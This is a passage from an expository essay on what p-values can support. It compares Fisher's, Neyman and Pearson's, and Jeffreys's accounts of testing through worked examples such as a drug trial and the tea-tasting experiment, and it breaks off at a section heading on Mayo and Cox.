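# What a p-value can support: the Fisherian, frequentist and Bayesian accounts and the attempts to reconcile them

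## What a p-value is, and one data set reported three ways

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model hold. A small p-value means that such a result would be rare under those assumptions, so researchers use p-values to judge how well data agree with a hypothesis. In fields such as medicine, psychology and economics, researchers by custom call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. Ting (2026) describes in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* how journal editors often use this threshold to decide whether a study offers anything new.

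Three schools of testing lie behind the custom, and all took shape in the 1920s and 1930s. Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, treated the p-value as a measure of evidence against a hypothesis. The Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman, working with Egon Pearson, built tests as decision rules with known error rates. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, computed the probability of the hypothesis itself. Berger (2003), in *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?*, used one small example to show how much their answers can differ. Berger uses the three names as labels for the schools and warns that the men's own views were much subtler.

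### The terms, on one example

The data are ten independent observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and known standard deviation σ. Berger gives no units, but suppose the observations are the changes in blood pressure of ten patients who take a new drug, and σ is 10 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

The null hypothesis, H0, is the hypothesis under test, here that the drug has no average effect (θ = 0). It is called a point null because it fixes θ at one exact value. The alternative hypothesis, H1, covers the other values θ might have, here every value except zero.

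A test statistic reduces the data to one number that grows as the data depart from the null. Berger uses z = √n × (sample mean) / σ, which is the sample mean divided by its standard error. The standard error, σ/√n, is the typical distance between a sample mean and the true mean, and with ten patients it is 3.2 mmHg. An average rise of 7.3 mmHg therefore gives z = 2.3, and a rise of 9.2 mmHg gives z = 2.9.

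If the null and the rest of the model hold, z follows the standard normal curve, a bell shape centred on zero. The p-value for z = 2.3 is the share of the area under that curve that lies at least 2.3 from zero in either direction, which is 0.021. For z = 2.9 it is 0.0037. A researcher who counted only rises in blood pressure as departures from the null would use one tail of the curve and get half the p-value. *Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context*, a paper of 2026, stresses that a p-value measures the distance between the data and the entire model, of which the null is only one part. If σ were really 15 mmHg, or if the ten readings influenced one another, small p-values could turn up too often even if the drug did nothing.

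Rejecting a true null is a Type I error. The researcher chooses the significance level, α, before seeing the data, and a test at level α makes this error in at most a share α of the cases where the null is true. With α = 0.05, the test in the example rejects H0 whenever z is at least 1.96 away from zero. Failing to reject a false null is a Type II error, and its probability is β. The power of the test, 1 − β, is the probability that it rejects the null when a stated alternative is true, and it depends on the true size of the effect. If the drug raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg on average, a test with ten patients has a power of 0.89, but if the average rise is 5 mmHg, the power is only 0.35.

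The likelihood is the probability of the observed data (or the probability density, if the data are continuous) as a function of θ. The data are held fixed and the hypothesis varies, which is the reverse of the p-value calculation. For an average rise of 7.3 mmHg, the likelihood is highest at θ = 7.3, and at θ = 0 it is 7% of that maximum. The likelihood doesn't include the probability of results more extreme than the one observed, whereas the p-value consists almost entirely of that probability.

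A Bayesian analysis adds probabilities for the hypotheses themselves. The prior probability of the null is the probability it has before the data come in, and the posterior probability is the one it has afterwards. The Bayes factor connects the two. With the null on top, it is

BF01 = (probability of the data under H0) / (probability of the data under H1),

and the posterior odds on the null are the prior odds multiplied by BF01. When the two hypotheses start level at one half each, this reduces to

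Pr(H0 given the data) = BF01 / (1 + BF01).

To calculate the denominator of the Bayes factor, a Bayesian has to average the probability of the data over the many values of θ that H1 allows, because each value gives the data a different probability. The weights for that average form a second prior, a distribution for the size of the effect, assuming there is one.

### The three reports

Berger gives Jeffreys a prior probability of one half on θ = 0 and spreads the other half over the remaining values in a Cauchy distribution with scale σ. The Cauchy is a bell-like curve with heavy tails, and half of its probability lies within one σ of zero, which is 10 mmHg in the drug example. Neyman has fixed α at 0.05 in advance. The three then report as follows.

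| School | What it reports | z = 2.3 | z = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | p-value | 0.021 | 0.0037 |
| Neyman | Type I error probability, α | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jeffreys | posterior probability of H0 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Jeffreys's figures are taken from Berger. Numerical integration of the stated prior gives about 0.30 and 0.10 instead, a difference too small to affect the comparison. Neyman would also report β, or a curve of power against effect size.

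At z = 2.3, a Fisherian sees a result that would occur in about two of every hundred trials of an inert drug, and takes it as fairly good evidence that the drug does something. On Jeffreys's account, the posterior probability that the drug does nothing is still 0.28. This corresponds to a Bayes factor of 0.39, so the data are only about two and a half times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Much of the gap between the two accounts comes from averaging over the effect sizes that the alternative allows. The data are fourteen times as probable under the best single value of θ as under the null, but the alternative also includes effects of 30 or 50 mmHg, under which the data are very improbable, and including them lowers the average.

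At z = 2.9, Fisher's p-value is less than a fifth of what it was and Jeffreys's posterior probability is less than half, while Neyman's α is unchanged. It would be the same even at z = 10, because α describes the test, which the researcher chose beforehand. Fisher and Jeffreys both thought this a serious fault. Jeffreys's answer also has a weakness, since it depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who began with a probability of 0.9 on the null would get a posterior probability of 0.78 from the same Bayes factor of 0.39.

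The numbers therefore measure different things and should not be expected to coincide. Berger objected that they can lead a scientist to different practical conclusions, so he proposed a way to make the reports agree. The disagreement arises mainly with precise nulls, such as θ = 0 or θ very close to 0. When the null is one-sided, such as the hypothesis that the drug does not raise blood pressure (θ ≤ 0), Fisher's number and Jeffreys's are often close.

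### Estimation, where the same interval serves all three

Fisher, Neyman and Jeffreys would have agreed on the numbers if the task had been to estimate θ. For a normal mean with known σ, all three endorse the interval within 1.96 standard errors of the sample mean. With an average rise of 7.3 mmHg, that is roughly 1.1 to 13.5 mmHg.

They disagree about what "95%" means. For Neyman the range is a confidence interval, and 95% is the proportion of intervals computed this way that would contain the true mean over many repetitions. He can say of any single interval only that it came from such a method. Jeffreys reads the range as a credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability for θ. Fisher gave it what he called a fiducial interpretation, an attempt to obtain a probability distribution for θ from the data without a prior. As Berger remarks, such a dispute can be strident and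 still make little difference to practice, because everyone reports the same two limits.

Jeffreys's 95% interval excludes zero, yet he gives zero a probability of 0.28, because he uses different priors for estimation and testing. For estimation, he spreads the prior evenly over all values of θ, so no single value has positive probability and the data largely determine the result. For testing, he assigns a positive prior probability to exactly zero, because he takes seriously the possibility that there is no effect, and the data then have to reduce that probability. Much of the disagreement between Bayesian tests and p-values is over whether zero should be given this prior probability.

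### Why p-values are uniform under a true null

If the null hypothesis is a point null and is true, the test statistic is continuous and the model is correct, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Much of the argument over p-values rests on this mathematical fact.

The proof starts with any number u between 0 and 1, say 0.05. Because the statistic is continuous, there is a cut-off that it exceeds with probability exactly u when the null is true. For u = 0.05 in the example, the cut-off is a distance of 1.96 from zero. The p-value is u or less exactly when the statistic reaches that cut-off, so under the null the probability of a p-value of u or less is u. This holds for every u between 0 and 1, which is the definition of a uniform distribution on that interval.

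In 10,000 trials of inert drugs, then, about 500 will yield p-values below 0.05. About 100 will fall between 0.04 and 0.05, and about 100 between 0.90 and 0.91. When the null is true, the distribution is flat at any sample size, so p-values near 1 are no more likely than p-values near 0, though people often expect a true null to produce large ones, at least when the sample is big. When the null is false, p-values cluster near zero. If the drug raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg, 89% of trials with ten patients give p below 0.05, and this percentage is the power of the test.

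When the data are counts, the p-value can take only certain values. If someone tosses a fair coin 20 times, 14 heads give a two-sided p-value of 0.115 and 15 heads give 0.041, with no possible value in between, so the probability that p is at or below 0.05 is 0.041 rather than 0.05. With a one-sided null such as θ ≤ 0, the researcher computes p at the boundary, θ = 0, and small p-values are rarer if the true mean is below zero than if it is exactly zero. Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, accordingly describes the usual requirement for a valid p-value as an inequality, in which the probability of a p-value of u or less under the tested model never exceeds u. This is enough to keep the Type I error rate at or below any chosen α.

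### Where the methods came from

Tail probabilities are older than any of the three schools. Karl Pearson, Egon's father, published the first general test of fit, the chi-squared test, in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable* (1900). He added up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, and worked out the probability P of a total at least as large. One of his examples used 26,306 throws of twelve dice, in which fives and sixes had come up too often. He obtained P = 0.000016, or odds of 62,499 to 1 against such deviations arising by chance, and thought it reasonable to conclude that the dice were biased.

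Fisher (1925) brought such calculations to working scientists in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. He noted that a normal variable falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean one time in 20, and called it "convenient to take this point as a limit". That book is largely why 0.05 became a widely used threshold.

Neyman and Egon Pearson argued that a probability computed under one hypothesis cannot by itself provide valuable evidence that the hypothesis is true or false. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they looked instead for rules of behaviour that would keep a scientist from being wrong too often in the long run. They illustrated the two kinds of error with an old problem of Laplace's, how many judges' votes a court should need to convict. A court can convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. Both risks can be controlled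 mathematically, but the investigator has to choose the balance between them.

Jeffreys published his tests in papers in 1935 and 1936 and in his 1939 book, *Theory of Probability*. When asked in 1983 for his main contribution to statistics, he named the significance test, "putting half the probability into a constant being 0" and spreading the other half over a range of values. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) trace this idea to his earlier work with Dorothy Wrinch. They also found that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had used a prior of the same form in 1932, on a problem in plant genetics. The name "Bayes factor" came later from the statistician I. J. Good, who credited Alan Turing with the term "factor".

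### The textbook hybrid

Few researchers learn this history. They learn a single procedure, often called null hypothesis significance testing. *Confusion Over Measures of Evidence (p's) Versus Errors (α's)* (Hubbard and Bayarri, 2003) describes it as an anonymous mixture of Fisher's ideas with Neyman and Pearson's. Following Neyman and Pearson, the researcher states a null and an alternative hypothesis, chooses α and is supposed to calculate the power, but very rarely does. The researcher next computes the test statistic and, from it, Fisher's p-value, then makes the mistake of reading p as the Type I error rate of the result in hand while also taking p < α as a measure of the evidence against the null.

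The mixture survives partly because its accept-or-reject decisions are correct. In the drug example, p is at most 0.05 exactly when z is at least 1.96 away from zero, so a follower of Neyman can use p to decide whether to reject. Greenland gives the matching definition of p as the smallest α at which the test would reject. But Hubbard and Bayarri insist that in this use only the fact that p fell below α counts. The researcher with z = 2.9 may say that the test wrongly rejects 5% of true nulls, but not that her own error rate is 0.37%.

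When the null hypothesis is true, p-values are uniformly distributed, so those below 0.05 average 0.025. If researchers reject at 0.05 and each reports their own p-value as the error rate, they will on average report half the rate at which their procedure rejects true nulls. This violates what Berger calls the frequentist principle, that over repeated use of a method, the average actual error should not exceed the average reported error.

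A p-value can be read as a hypothetical error rate. In their 1974 textbook, David Cox and David Hinkley describe p as the probability of wrongly declaring evidence against the null if one were to treat the data in hand as only just decisive. Greenland quotes this passage and thinks it invites confusion. The arithmetic is correct, but for z = 2.9 the error rate is that of a test with its cut-off at 2.9. Nobody chose that cut-off in advance or will go on using it, so the error rate gives no guarantee about the results that researchers actually report.

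The slip is easier to make because Fisher's followers called p the "level of significance" and Neyman gave α the same name. Neyman and Pearson also adopted Fisher's 5% and 1% levels for convenience, so the same values became customary for both quantities. Goodman (1993) objected that the combined method treats p as both an "observed error rate" and a measure of evidence, and that both readings are problematic. People who write about the foundations of statistics still make the slip. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), for example, defines p, α and the Type II error separately and correctly, but then describes the p-value as the probability of erroneous rejection.

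## Fisher: the p-value as graded evidence against a hypothesis

Fisher claimed less for a p-value than most textbooks now do. He read it as graded evidence against a hypothesis, not as the error rate of a decision, and he needed no rival hypothesis to compute it. His best-known illustration is an experiment on a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experiment appears in his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, in a chapter that an anthology republished as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956).

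### The tea-tasting experiment

The lady receives eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to sort them into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight. If she cannot taste any difference, she has 1 chance in 70 of sorting them all correctly, so a perfect score gives p = 0.014. The calculation uses only the null hypothesis that the order of pouring has no influence on her judgments.

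Suppose she gets three of each kind right and one wrong. There are 16 ways to do that, and Fisher adds the one perfect score to get 17 chances in 70, or p = 0.24. He included the perfect score because a result can be rare without being a sign of skill. If there were only one way to get three right and 16 ways to get all four, three right would be rare, but a guesser would often do better. Jeffreys objected that counting the better results lets outcomes that never happened count against a hypothesis. Fisher was not wholly consistent on this point. The encyclopedia article *Fisher, R. A. (1890–1962)* points out that his work on likelihood implies that unobserved outcomes are irrelevant, and that he sometimes said so.

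Randomising the order protects the calculation against differences between the cups, such as the thickness of the china, but not against a difference that the experimenter introduces along with the milk. If only the milk-first cups had sugar in them, a lady who sorted by sweetness would get all eight right half the time, rather than the calculated 1 time in 70.

Fisher held that an experiment can disprove the null hypothesis but never prove it. He also refused to use the opposite claim, that the lady can tell the difference, as a null hypothesis. That claim is too vague to test because it does not specify how often she would be right, and so gives no probabilities to calculate with. For the same reason, he thought that errors of the second kind have no meaning in a simple test of significance. He still wanted experiments to be sensitive. With twelve cups, the lady can get one of each kind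 wrong and still reach p = 37/924 = 0.040, so a larger experiment can detect a weaker ability. This is close to Neyman's idea of power, except that Fisher put no number on the ability she might have.

### What a small p-value leaves open

In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot observed that more boys than girls had been christened in London in each of 82 successive years. If each sex were equally likely to be ahead in any year, the probability of this would be 2⁻⁸². *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) uses this example to illustrate Fisher's reasoning. In his 1956 book, *Statistical Methods and Scientific Inference*, Fisher argued that when a p-value is small, either "an exceptionally rare chance has occurred" or the hypothesis is false.

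Fisher's argument resembles a proof by contradiction, but it is weaker. If a hypothesis rules out an observation and the observation occurs, the hypothesis is false. This inference, called modus tollens, fails when the hypothesis makes the observation only improbable. According to *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024), Fisher's conclusion also depends on the assumption that events of small probability do not normally happen.

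Fisher wrote in 1935 that a one-in-a-million event will occur with its proper frequency, however surprised we are that it should happen to us, and concluded that no isolated experiment can establish a natural phenomenon. He considered a phenomenon experimentally demonstrable when we know how to run an experiment that will "rarely fail to give us a statistically significant result". This standard applies to a series of experiments, and every experiment in the series must be counted. If the lady tasting tea repeats the eight-cup test ten times and scores perfectly in two, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is 0.0085. Fisher warned that leaving out the eight unsuccessful attempts would make the calculation invalid.

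Fisher gave the 5% level a modest role. In his 1925 book he used it to separate deviations worth following up from those that are not, and in 1935 he described it as a convenient way to ignore most of what chance produces. By 1956 he insisted that no scientist rejects hypotheses at one fixed level year after year, whatever the circumstances. A researcher who follows Fisher reports the p-value itself, because 0.0037 is stronger evidence than 0.021 even though both are below 0.05. According to *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014), Fisher treated a large p-value only as a reason to suspend judgment.

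### Fisher's case against acceptance sampling

By the 1950s many statisticians, following Neyman and the decision theorist Abraham Wald, were presenting tests as rules for making decisions. Fisher attacked this view in *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), comparing it to acceptance sampling, in which a buyer tests a few items from each consignment and returns it if too many fail. The buyer deals with a real series of consignments, so a long-run error rate describes something that will actually happen. The buyer can also put a price on each kind of mistake.

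Fisher argued that a scientist's position differs from the buyer's. A single experiment on a new question belongs to no actual series, so the statistician has to imagine the population of repetitions. Nobody can calculate the harm a wrong conclusion will do when other people will use it for unforeseen purposes. A scientist can also revise a conclusion when new data arrive, whereas the buyer's decision is final. Fisher blamed mathematicians with no personal contact with the natural sciences for confusing the two situations.

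Egon Pearson replied to Fisher in the same year that he, not Neyman, was the source of the original heresy, and that it had not come from Russian thinking about science and five-year plans. Neyman defended long-run error rates as the basis of any theory of tests. Fisher's early explanations had relied on frequencies too, as *Tests of Significance* (1984) notes, so the two sides had once been closer than the quarrel suggests. Fisher's objection has more force in some fields than in others. A drug regulator faces a real stream of applications and can estimate the harm of approving a useless drug, while a physicist with one measurement of a new effect has no such stream and cannot estimate the harm of a mistake.

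### Two tests of the same null that reject different outcomes

Christensen's *Testing Fisher, Neyman, Pearson, and Bayes* (2005) uses a small example to show that the two kinds of test serve different purposes. An observation r can take only four values, and θ labels the distribution it comes from. The null hypothesis is θ = 0, and the alternative, for tests that use one, is θ = 2.

| | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
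|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if θ = 0 | 0.980 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Probability if θ = 2 | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| First row divided by second | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.011 |
| Fisherian p-value for θ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The Fisherian test uses only the first row. It has no alternative hypothesis, so it ranks outcomes by how improbable they are under the null. The p-value is the total probability of all outcomes at least as improbable as the one observed. Outcomes 2 and 3 are the least probable and together have probability 0.01, so the test rejects θ = 0 at the 0.01 level if r is 2 or 3.

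The most powerful test at the same level rejects only at r = 4, where the ratio in the third row is smallest. Both tests reject a true null 1% of the time, but no outcome leads both to reject. If θ is 2, the most powerful test rejects the null with probability 0.9 and the Fisherian test with probability 0.002.

The Fisherian test is therefore close to useless for choosing between the two distributions. Christensen answers that it was never meant for that, because it checks whether one model is believable. A Fisherian can also test θ = 2 separately, and will reject both models if r is 2 or 3, because neither accounts well for such an observation. A procedure that has to pick one of the two can't show this.

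### Compatibility, S-values and p-value functions

Modern Fisherians make a more cautious claim. Greenland distinguishes a divergence p-value, which measures how far the data lie from what a model predicts, from a decision p-value, which a researcher only compares with α. He reads the first as an index of compatibility that runs from 0 to 1. Because it measures compatibility with the whole model, a small p-value doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In the tea experiment, for example, the wrong assumption might be that every cup had the same amount of sugar.

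The scale from 0 to 1 is awkward, because equal differences in p don't have equal importance. A fall from 0.94 to 0.91 is trivial, but a fall from 0.04 to 0.01 is large. Greenland and others therefore convert p into an S-value, or surprisal:

s = −log₂(p).

The unit is the bit, and each halving of p adds one bit. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, calculates the two falls as 0.05 bits and 2 bits. If a coin is not biased towards heads, the probability of s heads in s tosses is at most 2⁻ˢ, so s heads in a row supply s bits of information against that hypothesis. In the drug example from Berger, p = 0.021 is about 5.6 bits, between five and six heads in a row, and p = 0.0037 is about 8.1 bits. The customary threshold of 0.05 is only 4.3 bits, about as much evidence as four heads in a row, which would lead few people to call a coin biased.

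The S-value contains the same information as p, so its only advantage is that it is harder to misread. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend it because nobody is likely to mistake 5.6 bits for the probability of a hypothesis. In the preprint, they add that the S-value, like p, applies to the hypothesis and the background assumptions together.

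Rovetta goes further and says that the bits do not count even against the truth of the whole model, because the calculation assumes that the model is true and the model allows the observed result, however rarely. On this view, the bits count against the model's acceptability for some purpose, and any decision to give up the model also depends on the quality of the data, prior knowledge and the consequences of mistakes. This is far from the position of Fisher, who in 1955 wanted to keep such consequences out of scientific inference.

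Nothing in the method restricts it to an effect of zero. A researcher can compute a p-value for every possible value of θ, and the resulting curve is the p-value function. For ten patients with an average rise of 7.3 mmHg, it includes these points:

| True average effect, θ (mmHg) | p-value | S-value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| 7.3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
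| 15 | 0.015 | 6.1 |

The curve is symmetrical about 7.3, so the data are as compatible with a rise of 14.6 mmHg as with no effect. Readers cannot see this from a report that gives only the p-value for zero. The 95% interval, 1.1 to 13.5 mmHg, contains the values with p-values above 0.05, and Christensen notes that a Fisherian can define it this way without mentioning repeated sampling. Other cut-offs work equally well, and *For a proper use of frequentist inferential statistics in public health* recommends setting them at whole numbers of bits. The three-bit interval contains the values against which the data supply less information than three heads in a row would supply against a fair coin. It is the same as the 87.5% interval, here about 2.4 to 12.1 mmHg.

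The function also helps with large p-values. Ting calls compatibility with the null a very low bar, and the curve shows how many other values also meet it. But the language of compatibility can bring back the old dichotomy. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* (Mansournia, Nazemipour and Etminan, 2022) describes the confidence interval as the range of values compatible with the data. Rovetta has found authors who then call everything outside it incompatible, even though an effect of 13.6 mmHg is hardly less compatible with the data than one of 13.4.

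### When the rivals make the data just as improbable

The psychologist Jacob Cohen attacked Fisher's disjunction with a parody: most Americans are not members of Congress; this person is a member of Congress; therefore this person is probably not an American. The conclusion is absurd because a foreigner is even less likely to sit in Congress. On this view, data that are improbable under one hypothesis count as evidence against it only if some other hypothesis makes them more probable.

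Michael Lew defends Fisher in *To P or not to P* (2013), using Richard Hagen's reply that a null hypothesis is about the population a sample comes from, whereas Cohen's version is about the individual. If the hypothesis is that someone drew this person at random from all Americans, then meeting a member of Congress casts doubt on it. This repairs the example by supplying a better rival hypothesis, that whoever chose the person looked in the Capitol. Lew also concludes from a rare result that the null hypothesis is "probably false", which still doesn't follow from the p-value alone.

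Christensen's numerical example illustrates the difficulty. Observing r = 2 gives a p-value of 0.01 for the null hypothesis θ = 0, yet that observation is five times as probable under θ = 0 as under θ = 2. If those are the only two possibilities and they have equal prior probabilities, the null's posterior probability is 0.83. But the full example also includes θ = 1, under which r = 2 has probability 0.2, forty times its probability under the null. If the null has a prior probability of one half and each alternative has one quarter, the null's posterior probability is 0.047.

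The same p-value of 0.01 was therefore a false alarm with one list of rival hypotheses and a good warning with a longer list. Cohen's objection succeeds against anyone who uses p to choose between hypotheses already listed, a task for which Christensen himself prefers Bayesian methods. The objection is much weaker when nobody knows whether the list is complete, because a Bayesian who had not considered θ = 1 would have settled on the null with some confidence.

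### Where the test statistic comes from

To compute a p-value, a researcher has to decide which results count as more extreme, and that decision seems to need an alternative hypothesis. Fisher counted the cups that the lady sorted correctly. If she had put all eight in the wrong groups, he would have calculated p = 1, although this result also has only a 1 in 70 chance if she is guessing, and it suggests that she can taste the difference but has the names reversed. He counted correct answers because he had her claim in mind. Neyman argued more generally in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) that no purely probabilistic theory of tests is possible without alternative hypotheses.

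Ranking outcomes by their probability under the null, as in the four-outcome example, does not fully solve the problem, because with continuous data the ranking depends on the scale of measurement. The ranking does resolve an old puzzle about uniform distributions, in which every outcome is equally improbable, since it gives each outcome a p-value of 1. But suppose a quantity u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the null, and the observed value is 0.99. Every value of u has the same probability density, so p = 1. If the researcher records u² instead, the density is lowest near 1, and the same observation has p = 0.01. The null hypothesis alone does not determine which scale is right.

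Fisher accepted that the choice of test depends on more than the hypothesis being tested. In a 1956 passage quoted by Christensen, he wrote that "personal judgement may and should properly be exercised", and that the experimenter will choose tests sensitive to the ways in which the hypothesis might be wrong. Christensen defends this by arguing that the logic of the test doesn't depend on where the statistic came from. If the model is correct, any statistic chosen in advance will give p-values below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, whatever the experimenter hoped to find.

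The words "in advance" matter because Fisher also wrote that a hypothesis should be rejected if "any relevant feature" of the data is sufficiently rare. A researcher who examines 14 independent features of ordinary data has a 51% chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05. Christensen reports that Fisher did not worry about the number of tests as such, but did worry about tests that researchers pick after looking at the data.

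Fisher's reply therefore holds for the validity of a p-value, which depends only on the null model and a statistic fixed beforehand. But it gives him no way to measure how much better one valid statistic is than another. In Christensen's example, both tests are valid at the 0.01 level, but one has a 0.9 chance of detecting θ = 2 and the other has a 0.002 chance. Calculating those chances requires specifying the alternative θ = 2.

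## Neyman, Pearson and severe testing: the p-value within error control

Fisher left the choice of test statistic to the experimenter's judgment. Neyman and Pearson thought the statistics in common use had mostly come from "a happy intuition", and in 1933 they set out to calculate which statistic is best.

Neyman and Pearson's procedure begins with two hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible result. In the trial with ten patients, let H0 be an average effect of zero and H1 an average rise in blood pressure of 10 mmHg. Before seeing any data, the investigator chooses a set of possible results, called the rejection region. The probability that the result falls in this region is the Type I error rate, α, if H0 is true, and the power if H1 is true.

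Many rejection regions have the same α. One rule might reject H0 when the average rise is above 5.2 mmHg, and another when the average lies within 0.2 mmHg of zero. Each rule wrongly rejects H0 for 5% of inert drugs. But if the drug really raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg, the first rule rejects H0 94% of the time and the second about three times in 10,000. Neyman and Pearson argued that when regions have the same α, it doesn't matter which samples cause the false rejections, so the investigator should choose the one with the most power.

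### The lemma

The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies that region. For each possible result x, divide its probability under H1 by its probability under H0. Put the results with the highest ratios into the rejection region, and continue down the list until the region's total probability under H0 reaches α. The region then contains every x for which

p1(x) / p0(x) ≥ c,

where c is the cut-off that gives the chosen α. No other region with the same α has more power.

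The proof compares the lemma's region with any other region that has the same α, leaving out the results that both contain. The remainders have equal probability under H0 because the totals are equal. Every result left in the lemma's region has a ratio of at least c, so the probability of that remainder under H1 is at least c times its probability under H0. Every result left in the other region has a ratio below c, so the probability of that remainder under H1 is at most c times its probability under H0. The other region therefore cannot have more power.

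In the drug example the ratio is e^(m − 5), where m is the average rise in mmHg. It grows with m, so the best region consists of all averages above a cut-off, which is 5.2 mmHg for α = 0.05. An alternative of 3 or 20 mmHg changes the formula, but the ratio still grows with m, so the region stays the same. The same test is therefore the most powerful against every positive effect. Neyman and Pearson noted that in such cases even knowing the exact prior probabilities of the alternatives could not improve the test. If the drug might also lower blood pressure, no single region is best against every alternative. The usual two-sided test splits α between the two tails, which lowers the power against a rise of 10 mmHg from 0.94 to 0.89.

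The lemma could also improve on existing practice. Neyman and Pearson used five observations from a normal population with a known mean to test, at α = 0.01, whether the standard deviation had a stated value. When the true standard deviation is twice that value, a test based on the spread of the observations around their own average misses the difference 49% of the time. The lemma's test, which uses the spread around the known mean, misses it 42% of the time.

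Such a test limits how often its user makes errors, but gives no information about whether H0 is true in a particular case. Neyman called this use of data "inductive behaviour". Accepting a hypothesis in this sense means taking some action, such as not announcing a discovery, and doesn't require believing the hypothesis.

### The p-value as a borderline alpha

Greenland's definition of p as the smallest α at which the test would reject belongs to this programme. With z = 2.3, the two-sided test rejects at α = 0.03, where the cut-off for |z| is 2.17, but not at α = 0.02, where it is 2.33. The p-value is the borderline α, 0.021. It tells a reader who will accept only a 1% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis that their own test would not have rejected. Mayo, in *Are P Values Error Probabilities?*, quotes Erich Lehmann and Joseph Romano, who recommend reporting p for this reason in their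 standard Neyman–Pearson textbook.

A researcher who reports p instead of α as the error rate breaks the frequentist principle, because the p-values of true nulls rejected at the 0.05 level average only 0.025. Reporting 2p would raise that average to 0.05, but Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, rejects this fix because α is a property of the test and 2p is not the error rate of anything.

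Berger also argues that Neyman was thinking of repeated use on different real problems, where some nulls are true and others false. The actual error rate is then the share of rejections in which the null was true. One of Berger's examples takes four observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and tests a null mean of −1 against an alternative of 1, rejecting when the sample average is positive. If half the nulls are true, 2.3% of the rejections are wrong, but the p-values average only about a twentieth of that. α can also understate the actual error rate, since with α = 0.05, a power of 0.5 and half the nulls true, 9% of rejections are wrong.

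The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo objected to this reading of Neyman in a comment published with Berger's 2003 paper. Neyman's α limits how often true nulls are rejected, whatever proportion of nulls is true, whereas the share of rejections that are wrong depends on which pool of hypotheses someone chooses. For a trial testing whether hormone replacement therapy raises the risk of breast cancer, the pool might contain all treatments or only hormonal drugs, and all diseases or only cancers, and each choice would give a different proportion of true nulls. Her objection supports using α as an error rate, but it doesn't justify quoting p as one, because p understates the rate by half even when every null is true.

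### Lehmann's case for a single theory

Lehmann, Neyman's first student at Berkeley, argued in 1993 that Fisher's theory and Neyman and Pearson's are largely one theory. Mayo (2017), in *Erich Lehmann's 100 Birthday*, reproduces the main passages. Fixed significance levels, usually associated with Neyman, came from Fisher, whose tables listed only selected percentage points and so suited a verdict at a set level. Pearson later acknowledged that these tables had suggested the idea of choosing the Type I risk in advance. Fisher also wanted experiments to be sensitive, which is the idea of power, though he did not use that term. Lehmann advised researchers to report p routinely and also to state whether the result is significant at any level they like.

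Hubbard and Bayarri were not persuaded by Lehmann's argument and maintained that p as evidence is incompatible with α as an error rate. The argument does show that one researcher can carry out both procedures on the same data without contradiction, but it doesn't settle whether a p-value of 0.021 means anything more than that it is below 0.05.

Lehmann thought the serious difference was over which repetitions an error rate should refer to. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the drug trial has ten patients or twenty. With α = 0.05 averaged over both outcomes of the toss, the most powerful test against a rise of 10 mmHg wrongly rejects the null hypothesis 8.2% of the time with ten patients and 1.8% with twenty. Its average power is 0.976, slightly higher than the 0.967 of a test that keeps the error rate at 5% for each sample size. But a researcher who knows that the trial had ten patients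 would mislead readers by reporting a 5% error rate for the first test.

Fisher was inclined to condition, that is, to compute the error rate only over trials of the same size as the one actually run. Lehmann agreed that when conditioning and power conflict, the choice of repetitions comes first. He called the lack of clear principles for making that choice a fundamental gap in the theory, and Berger's conditional error rates are an attempt to fill it.

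### Error control without evidence

Lehmann and Romano write in their textbook that p "gives an idea of how strongly the data contradict the hypothesis". The psychologist Daniël Lakens disagrees. When Muff and colleagues proposed treating p as a continuous measure of evidence, he replied in *Why p-values should be interpreted as p-values* (2021) that it is not a valid one. In his view, p-values serve error control, in which researchers compare p with α and act on the result, knowing how often this policy will mislead them.

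Cohen's objection to Fisher, which applies to p-values just below 0.05, is one reason to side with Lakens. In a trial with twenty patients, an inert drug has a 1% chance of producing a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05. A drug that raises blood pressure by 10 mmHg has only a 0.18% chance, because most of its p-values would be much smaller. At the 5% level, we would reject "no effect" if p = 0.045, even though that result favours "no effect" over "10 mmHg" by more than five to one. The result might still favour a smaller effect, such as 4 mmHg, over none, but we can't tell from p alone.

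When editors of physiotherapy journals urged authors to replace p-values with estimates, Lakens answered that estimates are not evidence either, and that no statistical method can provide the probability that a null hypothesis is true. A Bayesian would reject the last point, since a prior makes it possible to calculate that probability. *D Lakens responds to confidence interval crusading journal editors* (2022) includes excerpts from his exchange with the editors.

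### Mayo and Cox on evidence from error probabilities

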